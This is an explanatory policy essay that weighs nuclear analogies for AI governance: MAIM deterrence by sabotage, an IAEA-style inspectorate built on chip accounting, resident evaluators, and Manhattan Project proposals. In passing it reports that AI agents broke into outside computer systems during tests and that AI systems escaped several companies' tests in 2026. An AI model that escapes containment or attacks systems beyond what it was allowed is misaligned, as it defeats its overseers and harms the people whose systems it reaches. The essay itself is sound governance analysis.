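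One weakness in the comparison is that an American president who refuses to launch keeps American missiles in their silos, whereas if Altman refuses to release a model, a competitor may release a similar one a few months later. Requiring a second signature inside one company therefore helps less than a rule that applies to every company. Also, nobody can recall a launched missile, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch off access, as long as it has not published the weights. A law requiring a second opinion would do the most good just before the weights are published, because the company cannot reverse that decision.

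### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most ambitious idea borrowed from nuclear strategy is a theory of deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They modelled it on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

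The nuclear version works as follows. Suppose one country is thinking of destroying its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. If enough of them survive, the rival will retaliate with devastating effect. The attacker knows this in advance and so does not attack, and the rival can afford to wait because waiting is safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make an attack worthwhile:

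V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the attack destroys all the rival's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of attacking. If D is 100 and I is 1, an attack with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 12. That threshold rises to 910 with a 10% chance and 10,000 with a 1% chance. Submarines that an enemy cannot find keep π very low, so no realistic prize is large enough.

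The same paper argues that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) has no equivalent of those submarines, so waiting is no longer safe. The paper assumes that a leader that succeeds and controls its AI will dominate the other side completely, leaving it unable to retaliate. If the leader loses control, the other side suffers the disaster as well.

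MAIM therefore moves the threat earlier. If one side bids for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a rival sabotages the project before it succeeds. The rival could secretly spoil a training run, attack the project's computers over the internet or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect each side to hold back because it knows the other could wreck its project. The timing matters because sabotage is useless once the project has succeeded, whereas nuclear retaliation can deter an attack even though it comes afterwards.

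The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says that any country making a deterrent threat has to communicate a clear red line and credibly commit itself to a response that would do real harm to whoever crosses it. The paper argues that MAIM as proposed does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

The most obvious difference is that a bid for superintelligence crosses no clear red line. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put the clear red line of a nuclear attack first in their list of what makes nuclear deterrence work. From outside, a bid for superintelligence might look like the training of a better programming assistant, and an advance that came from a new algorithm might not show in the size of a data centre. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals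 would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proposers suggest. A government with poor information might attack a harmless project or wait until a dangerous one had succeeded.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a threat to attack a rival's AI programme would be credible. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over activity that appears harmless. But they do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it had plain evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

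Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find deterrence appealing because it would slow both sides down, but they worry about escalation. If companies made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile attacks, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends tighter security for chips and model weights, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. This partly conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, since a data centre that is harder to steal from will often be harder to sabotage.

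Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated some of these problems. They proposed that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They repeated the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argued that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so governments should try to make those threats more stable.

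That is a reasonable answer to the charge that MAIM is reckless, but a less convincing one to the charge that it would not work, because a state that doubts its rival's intentions may still be unable to tell when to act. The stabilising measures also require rivals to agree on red lines and let each other see into their data centres. Governments that could do this would already have much of what they need for a treaty, and might prefer one to a standing threat of sabotage.

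A lot also depends on whether the winner of an AI race could disarm everyone else. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, the country that loses the race can still retaliate, so it has much less reason to attack a data centre. If he is wrong, countries are under strong pressure to strike first and have no good way of knowing when to do it. An adviser who tells a minister that MAIM is the AI version of a system that kept the peace for 40 years would leave out that question.

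### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

In *Today's AI Threat* (2024), an essay listed by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack prefer to compare AI to nuclear winter rather than to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. They object to the comparison with an attack because they think it encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail in countries that had no part in the war. They argue that AI similarly disrupts connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. Their examples are disinformation that creates distrust, algorithms that increase polarisation and synthetic media that weaken people's shared sense of reality.

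This comparison draws a government's attention to slow, unintended damage and to people far from the companies that cause it. It gives the government a reason to fund research into how harms spread and to help the institutions that have to absorb them. These are useful additions to a debate about superintelligence, in which a ministry of education or an election authority may see no role for itself.

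But nuclear winter also begins with a nuclear war, so the surest way to prevent it is to prevent the war. The essay dates from February 2024, when it was easier to treat sudden harm from AI as speculation. Since then, AI agents have broken into outside computer systems during tests, and several of those attacks ended long before anyone noticed. A hospital needs protection in place before an agent suddenly attacks its network, whereas an election authority can plan for a gradual loss of trust in what voters see online.

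## What would an IAEA for AI do, and which other agencies have been proposed as models?

People who want to copy a nuclear institution for AI usually choose the IAEA. The agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and helps them use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and research. It does not run the plants it inspects and cannot punish a government that cheats. A legislator who hears "an IAEA for AI" may imagine something much stronger, such as a world police force for data centres.

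### How the agency acquired its powers

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953. He wanted the nuclear powers to contribute uranium to a common store that other countries could draw on for peaceful purposes. The agency's statute took effect in 1957. At first, inspectors could check only the material and equipment that a government had agreed to put under their supervision, so the same government could build another reactor and keep them out of it.

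Fear that nuclear weapons would spread led to wider powers for the IAEA. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, US defense secretary Robert McNamara thought eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, including Sweden, Japan and Australia. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore worked together on what became the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament.

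The inspectors still concentrated on what governments had declared. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the inspectors regularly visited, and they learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, more than 43 years after Eisenhower's speech. A country that accepts the protocol reports far more about its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, but governments can still decline it. An AI agency could also start weak and gain powers after its first failures, if governments think they have that much time.

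### Safeguards, step by step

The IAEA uses the term "safeguards" for its accounting, monitoring and inspections. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) catalogues 24 tools that the agency's staff use. The process starts when a plant's operator counts and measures the nuclear material and declares its type, quantity, location and form (such as pellets or powder), along with any changes since the last report.

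The agency then checks the books, much as an auditor would check a warehouse:

missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. It should have 410 kg left. If the closing count finds 409 kg, measurement error or residue in the pipes might explain the missing kilogram. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough to make a bomb, and it plans its checks to catch a loss of that size in time for governments to react.

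Inspectors visit the plant to check the operator's figures. They count items, take samples and examine the cameras and seals they left on earlier visits. Analysts compare the results with the government's declarations and with outside information, including trade data, scientific papers and news reports. About once a year they decide whether the country is keeping its promises. Krawec thinks the system works because these checks overlap, so a government that lies in a declaration also has to keep the lie from showing up in the camera footage, samples and trade records.

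The last step, referral, is the weakest because governments decide what to do about the inspectors' findings. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes what happened after whistleblowers exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in the early 2000s. The IAEA inspected, found violations and reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Its findings mattered throughout the sanctions and negotiations that followed. Under an agreement that took effect in 2016, Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018.

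### From OpenAI's post to the call for a framework

The idea of an AI counterpart became prominent with OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for projects above a certain level of ability or compute. Such an agency could carry out inspections, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed systems. Tracking compute and energy use would make this practical. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

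They wanted to exempt models below the threshold from licences and audits, and they put the systems of 2023 below it. The proposal would therefore not have restricted anything OpenAI was selling at the time.

Guterres said in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. He set up an advisory body, which reported in September 2024. Its proposals included an exchange for technical standards, a framework for sharing data and a small AI office at the UN. The United Nations reported that he fully supported these proposals. The advisers did not recommend an agency with inspection powers at that stage, though they thought one might become necessary if the risks grew.

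The UN then created two of the milder institutions. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its members, who number 40 according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every country, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. In his opening remarks, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres complained that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan and without consent".

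Interest in a stronger body revived in September 2026, after AI systems had broken out of several companies' tests. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published, a group of national leaders and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI passed agreed levels of ability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries among the signatories but noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a separate global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

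American policy was moving in another direction. That month, President Trump had company executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Some of the companies wanted more than self-regulation. Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026) quotes an Associated Press report that the heads of major AI firms "pleaded with" the UN to regulate their technology.

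On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres gave governments a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight as his suggested starting point. Governments could plausibly write these down in a year. An inspectorate would take longer. The IAEA's statute came into force more than three years after Eisenhower proposed the agency, at a time when few countries had anything to inspect.

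The hosts in Barbados also raised the IAEA's other role, which is helping countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of compute. Eisenhower's common store of uranium had a similar purpose. A country with no frontier AI company has little reason to accept inspections unless it gets something in return, and proposals that copy only the IAEA's inspections don't offer it anything.

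### What inspectors could count

An AI inspectorate would need something to count, and most proposals choose chips. Take a training run of 10^26 operations, the level that the largest runs probably passed in 2025. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of recent years, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. In practice it might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run then needs:

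10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could get 2.9 million chip-days by running about 29,000 chips for 100 days. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. A site like that would be hard to hide from the electricity company or satellites.

The IAEA's bookkeeping also works for chips. If a data centre starts the year with 30,000 chips, receives 2,000 and scraps 500, it should have 31,500. If inspectors count only 31,200, 300 are missing. Those 300 chips would take about 26 years to complete the same training run, so one loss of this size is tolerable. But the chips from a hundred such losses could complete it in under 100 days if somebody could bring them together, so the agency would need to add up its figures across sites and countries.

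The threshold for concern would have to change more often than the 8 kg threshold for plutonium. If better methods let a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the operations, 2,900 chips would be enough. Newer chips can also each perform more operations, so fewer would be needed.

In one respect, AI chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like uranium itself. Training does not use them up, and the same chips can be used to design medicines one month and malware the next. Inspectors can sample uranium to measure how enriched it is, and thus how close it is to weapons grade, but counting chips shows them only a data centre's capacity. Uppsala University (2026) therefore suggests continuous monitoring of compute as the main check, with visits as a backup, by analogy with the IAEA's cameras and seals. Researchers there found that international inspectorates use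 remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly.

Even good monitoring of compute would measure danger indirectly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the size of a training run as a stand-in for danger because the science of AI safety is too immature for an international body to approve developers' safety arguments instead.

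Once training is over, accounting cannot detect the theft of a model. A stocktake would reveal the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. The copy would also be easy to carry, since a trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An agency could search people at the door and monitor the network, but a later count would not reveal that these security measures had failed.

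### Whether the comparison with uranium is good enough

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that safeguards would be unworkable for AI because software leaves no equivalent of the tiny traces of nuclear material that inspectors can detect. They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The incidents of 2026 weaken that second point somewhat, though they came nowhere close to a catastrophe. The first point is right about model weights but less convincing about large data centres, which inspectors can find without relying on such traces.

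Critics and defenders draw opposite conclusions from the same chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher whom the 2023 post thanks, says he thinks this makes the chip supply chain much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing for AI Frontiers, reply that the concentration is temporary. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and slightly older methods spread quickly. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody can get elsewhere.

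The two sides are partly answering different questions. Horowitz and Kahn ask whether controls can keep useful AI from spreading, and they are probably right that controls cannot do so for long. Brundage wants to know where the largest data centres are and whether they meet minimum standards. That can work even if thousands of companies have weaker models, as long as the biggest projects stay big. Brundage acknowledges that inspectors could track the ten largest data centres, but that tracking the top hundred would be much harder and the top thousand harder still.

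Brundage wrote after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, even though few people doubted the agency's main findings about Iran. He describes a "last mile" problem, in which inspectors can measure enriched uranium fairly well but cannot easily tell whether a government has decided to build a weapon. The American and Israeli governments reportedly disagreed about whether Iran had. For AI, the equivalent might be telling whether a company has quietly switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

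The warning might also come too late. The 2016 agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, so diplomats would have time to respond if it broke the rules. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for AI might be months, but could conceivably be hours or less. He hopes AI auditors could help inspectors keep up, but leaves open whether anyone could make those systems trustworthy enough.

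Even ordinary material accounting suffered after the strikes. Iran suspended co-operation, inspectors left in July 2025, and the agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium it had measured before the war.

### Inspecting the United States and China

An exact copy of the IAEA would not fully inspect the countries that build most frontier AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers it recognises choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. If an AI treaty gave the United States and China a similar exemption, inspectors could count chips in countries such as Norway and Kenya but not in most of the world's largest data centres.

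*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates two kinds of nuclear verification that people in AI tend to mix up. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian programme stays civilian. Arms control treaties let rivals check each other's weapons, under rules they negotiate for the purpose. Some of these treaties rely on remote sensors, while others are very intrusive. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on frontier AI would belong to the second kind, so the IAEA is probably the wrong nuclear precedent for addressing a race between those two governments.

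Referral would be no easier. If an AI agency reported an American or Chinese violation to the Security Council, the accused country could veto any action. Wasil points to the chemical weapons inspectorate, which found Syria in breach of its treaty. Member states suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia supported Syria in the Security Council and blocked anything stricter.

Wasil and Brundage both still see some value in verification. Wasil thinks an agreement that eventually breaks down could still give researchers decades to learn how to control advanced AI. Brundage expects rivals to share some interests, since nobody wants AI to escape control or help terrorists make biological weapons. In Brundage's view, audits against a basic standard would reassure each side that the other was not abandoning caution altogether.

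Technical work can begin before such an agreement exists. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres. Some of these methods need little or no help from the suspected country. Krawec mentions research by Baker and colleagues on tamper-proof chips, human inspectors and cryptographic signatures. Panda and McKeon value this work, but warn that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technical problems have. They want nuclear and AI specialists to exchange experience now, even though a deal looks unlikely.

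Krawec's ratings show that the feasibility of using IAEA tools for AI depends heavily on politics. Of three tools she discusses in detail, she rates a public database of open information about AI the most feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by companies come next. A confidential inventory of each data centre's hardware, the closest match to uranium accounting, comes last because a central body would first need the power to demand it.

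### Models for other jobs

Several existing bodies do parts of what people want from an IAEA for AI.

| Model | What the original does | Closest AI counterpart in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assesses published research for governments | The UN's scientific panel |
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Runs shared research facilities | No joint laboratory for the most advanced AI |
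| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets standards that national authorities apply | Calls for common standards and shared incident reports |
| Drug regulators | Decide whether a product may go on sale | Government testing that is often voluntary |
| Nuclear power regulators | License and inspect plants | Audit laws such as the one in Illinois, without licences |
| Bank examiners | Supervise banks from inside, with legal powers | METR staff inside Anthropic, by agreement |
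| IAEA | Checks declarations and inspects sites | None |

Of the proposed models, governments have most fully copied the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Afina and Lewis recommended it in 2023 to give all countries complete and varied evidence. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the UN's AI panel does this job, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The IPCC's main reports take years, partly because governments approve the summaries line by line. That makes the findings hard for governments to disown, but an AI panel that worked at the same speed would describe AI models no longer in use. The AI panel also can't enter a laboratory, so it depends on what companies publish or choose to share.

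CERN appeals to people who want to replace the race between companies rather than regulate it. Wasil quotes Demis Hassabis's view that a "CERN for AI" would be the best path for the final years of work on artificial general intelligence. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI safety institute, imagined something similar as an island, a highly secure facility where an international team would do research that was forbidden everywhere else. As Wasil points out, governments would then have to detect secret projects outside the island, so this plan also needs an inspectorate. The name is also misleading, because a legislator might vote for a CERN for AI expecting open science. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public, whereas a laboratory for superintelligence would have to keep many of its results secret.

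Civil aviation offers a different way to enforce rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes standards, and national authorities certify aircraft and license pilots. ICAO cannot ground a plane, but the United States can, without Security Council action, stop airlines from adding American routes if their home regulator falls below ICAO's standards. Governments could similarly refuse market access to AI companies from countries without adequate supervision, though this would have less effect on the United States, which has most of the leading companies and a huge domestic market.

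Airlines and their regulators learn from near misses as well as crashes, and Guterres asked in Barbados for the same openness about AI. Horowitz and Kahn prefer ICAO to the IAEA because ICAO manages a technology meant to be widely available. They also suggest the International Telecommunication Union, as do Afina and Lewis, who like that its members regularly revise the rules for radio. The members make these revisions at conferences held only every three or four years.

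Drug regulation puts the burden of proof on the company. Afina and Lewis suggest releasing AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines. In UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, Guterres makes the same comparison when discussing children, who get a medicine only after someone has shown that it is safe. But a drug treats a particular illness at a particular dose, while a general-purpose model has too many uses to run a trial for each.

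A company needs the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people, as well as to sell it. People who cite the FDA as a model for AI often think only of approval before sale, which would come too late for incidents during testing, like those of 2026. A rule for AI that matched the FDA's earlier check would require a regulator to approve the containment before a developer tested a model's most dangerous abilities.

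Nuclear power regulators supervise for longer still. The American regulator licenses a plant before it operates and keeps resident inspectors on site afterwards. Banks have a similar arrangement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from the non-profit evaluator METR would have access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

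Resident staff are well placed to deal with Brundage's last mile. They might notice from internal messages and meetings that engineers had disabled a safety feature, which counting chips would not reveal. The comparison with bank examiners is weakest on authority. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can fine the bank or order it to change its practices, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. But METR's staff can tell the public much more than bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential.

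Supervisors do not always use their legal powers. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not made sure the bank fixed them quickly enough. A law that put examiners inside AI companies would therefore need to specify which findings require the regulator to act, and how soon.

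## What does a Manhattan Project for AI commit a government to?

People who cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the first atomic bombs, want a government to make sure that its own side builds something first, whereas those who cite the IAEA want governments to inspect what others build. Taken literally, the Manhattan Project comparison would commit a government to pursuing a single goal in secret, owning the plants and the product, and spending heavily until it had beaten a rival. American officials have used the name for several plans since 2024, but none involves all of these commitments.

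### The original project

Between the discovery of fission and the first bombs, the American effort went through three years of half-hearted committee work and then three years of major commitment. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) dates the change to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the project got a priority rating that moved it up the queue for scarce supplies. The government spent more than 100 times as much in the second period as in the first.

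The Manhattan Project cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. In 1944, the peak year, it used 0.4% of American GDP. It employed about 125,000 people at its height, almost one in a thousand Americans. Most of the work was construction. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where enormous plants enriched uranium, received 60% of the money, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4%. The government owned the plants and the bombs, but contractors employed most of the workers.

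Groves had one goal, a bomb in time to affect the war, but he funded several ways to reach it. His teams developed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb at the same time, and tried every promising method of separating uranium. On 16 July 1945, a test explosion in New Mexico showed that the plutonium design worked.

Fear of a German bomb was a key reason for the Manhattan Project, but Germany turned out to be far behind. German physicists had mismeasured graphite, a material that makes a reactor much easier to build, and never discovered the mistake. According to Scientific American, the German bomb effort stopped in 1944. Given the fear of a German bomb, Ord finds it puzzling that the Americans did so little spying on Germany before D-Day. The project continued after that threat had gone, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan, whose own nuclear programme had reached only about 100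 researchers.

### What Washington has said and what it has funded

The most literal official proposal is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. The commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI) first among its 32 recommendations, and all 12 members approved the report. It wanted Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defense secretary to give AI suppliers a DX rating, which makes suppliers fill those orders before others.

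That rating is a close modern equivalent of the one Groves obtained. The rest of the recommendation looks more like procurement than like Oak Ridge. It did not include government ownership of the models, specify a sum or set safety conditions.

Chris Wright, the energy secretary, adopted the phrase three months later. WPLN, a Nashville radio station, quotes him at Oak Ridge on 28 February 2025: "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2." He was launching an AI session for OpenAI staff and more than 1,000 of his department's scientists, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). He also promised to promote nuclear power at the site. At Los Alamos he warned that coming second in AI would be "equally harrowing", according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan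 Project’*. Neither speech set up a programme to build AGI. One of the department's clean-up officials has since used the name for land redevelopment too, describing a "Manhattan Project 2.0 vision" for former nuclear sites in Tennessee and Ohio.

President Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), issued on 24 November 2025, called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But it directed the Energy Department to build a computing platform on which scientists could use AI and federal data for research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order does not mention AGI, and everything in it depends on funding from Congress.

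McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that administration officials also compared the mission to the Apollo programme. Apollo is the better match in one respect, because it was a civilian programme carried out in public.

By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) covered 18 research projects and put the first year's total at 297. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) lists $159 million for the larger awards and $96 million for early-career researchers.

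Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft allowed at most about $468 million for Genesis work, and by late November Congress had not passed a budget for the new financial year. Companies had pledged $2.5 billion, much of it as computing time and access to models. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding". Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Gil also had to rebut reports that his office was diverting money from other research.

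The Manhattan Project cost about 0.75% of one year's GDP. The same share of a roughly $30 trillion American economy would be $225 billion. The Genesis Mission's commitments from agencies and companies add up to about $7.5 billion, a thirtieth as much. The mission's aim of doubling scientific productivity within a decade may well be worth that money, but a legislator who votes for it is funding research grants and computers, not a crash programme to build AGI.

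### Where the features match

| Feature | Manhattan Project | Frontier AI development | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A usable bomb | General abilities and products, with no agreed end point | Faster scientific research |
| Ownership | Government, through contractors | Mostly private companies | Government platform with private partners |
| Secrecy | Secret until Hiroshima | Companies sell the models and guard their methods | Public awards, with controls on sensitive data |
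| Cost | About 0.75% of a year's GDP | Hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly private | About $7.5 billion in commitments |
| Workforce | 125,000 at its peak | Divided among competing companies | Teams on 297 projects |
| Proof of success | One test explosion | Many tests with uneven results | Annual progress reports |
| Rival | Germany, wrongly believed to be close | Chinese companies a few months behind | China, though the order does not name it |

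The Manhattan Project and frontier AI are most alike in cost. In both, most of the money goes to facilities and equipment, and the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes capital commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars. American companies are therefore already spending on the scale of a Manhattan Project without a government in charge.

In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) also compares the builders' motives. Many Manhattan Project physicists knew that the bomb could threaten humanity but kept working on it, for reasons that Tallarita thinks AI developers now repeat. If so, warnings from inside AI laboratories are unlikely to stop the work by themselves.

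The analogy is much weaker on ownership. No companies were selling atomic bombs in 1942, so Roosevelt could start a project without taking over anyone's business. The economic historian Adam Tooze argues in a Chinese-language Caixin column, *No, the AI Race Is Not Today's "Manhattan Project"* (2026), that the AI threat is new because it came from the private sector, in particular from the technology and business of search engines and advertising. A state project today would have to take over the AI companies, buy them, or compete with them for engineers and chips. The commission's plan avoids that choice by paying the companies, which would probably leave them in control of what they build and sell.

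Tooze also distrusts the comfort that such comparisons offer. He writes in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026) that uncertain people turn to history and find a story with a reassuring ending. The Manhattan Project can reassure ministers in this way because they already know that it succeeded.

AI competition also has no finish line, according to an article in Lawfare, and the Asia Society agrees that no single threshold would make a country all-powerful. The commission defines AGI first as at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, and then as better than the sharpest human minds at every task. A system might meet the first standard well before the second. In 2026, AI settled famous mathematical problems while the best result on the Remote Labor Index was still below half. A government that promised to be first to AGI could therefore announce victory early, or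 keep spending long after it had what it needed, and no single test would show which it was doing.

Supporters of a crash programme can reply that the race ends when one side gets far enough ahead to stop the others catching up. A commentator for the Lowy Institute doubts that this can happen, because Chinese laboratories would probably follow an American breakthrough closely, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. The Asia Society puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, down from 12–14 months. A three-month lead might be decisive if AI were rapidly improving itself, but otherwise so short a monopoly would be a weak reason for a crash programme.

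### The case for a state project

Security is one good reason to want a state project anyway. A government can protect a model's weights by guarding buildings, vetting staff and hunting for foreign agents more thoroughly than a company that is trying to hire quickly and please customers.

Scale used to be another reason. A state can reserve land, electricity and chips for a single purpose, and a DX rating would help it do so. But companies have shown they can raise the money, so this argument now applies mainly to things money cannot buy quickly, such as grid connections.

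The strongest argument for a Manhattan Project for AI is public control. A public project that replaced the competing companies could pause training, test a model for a year and release nothing, and no domestic rival would benefit. Its managers would answer to elected politicians, whom voters can remove.

The original project is a poor example of public control, though. Harry Truman knew almost nothing about it until he became president. Roosevelt confined nuclear policy to a small political committee, and Vannevar Bush, his science adviser, told the scientists not to discuss it. Ord calls this a large mistake, because scientists were doing much of the best thinking about policy. In July 1945 the physicist Leó Szilárd and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan full surrender terms and a chance to accept them. The petition went through James Byrnes,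 who opposed it, and never reached the president. Groves later dismissed many of the people who had signed.

Byrnes had already told Szilárd that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Ord thinks that concern should have played no part in a decision to bomb cities. The managers of a $225 billion AI project would face similar pressure to use what they had built, even if the tests were going badly.

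*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the Manhattan Project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about preventing espionage. Congress corrected some of this in 1946, when it gave atomic energy to a civilian commission and created a joint committee to oversee it. A legislator who wants a state AI project for the sake of public control should probably ask for civilian control and legislative oversight from the start. The law should probably also require independent safety reviewers and set a rule about who may release or use the result, though each of these provisions would make the project less like the Manhattan Project.

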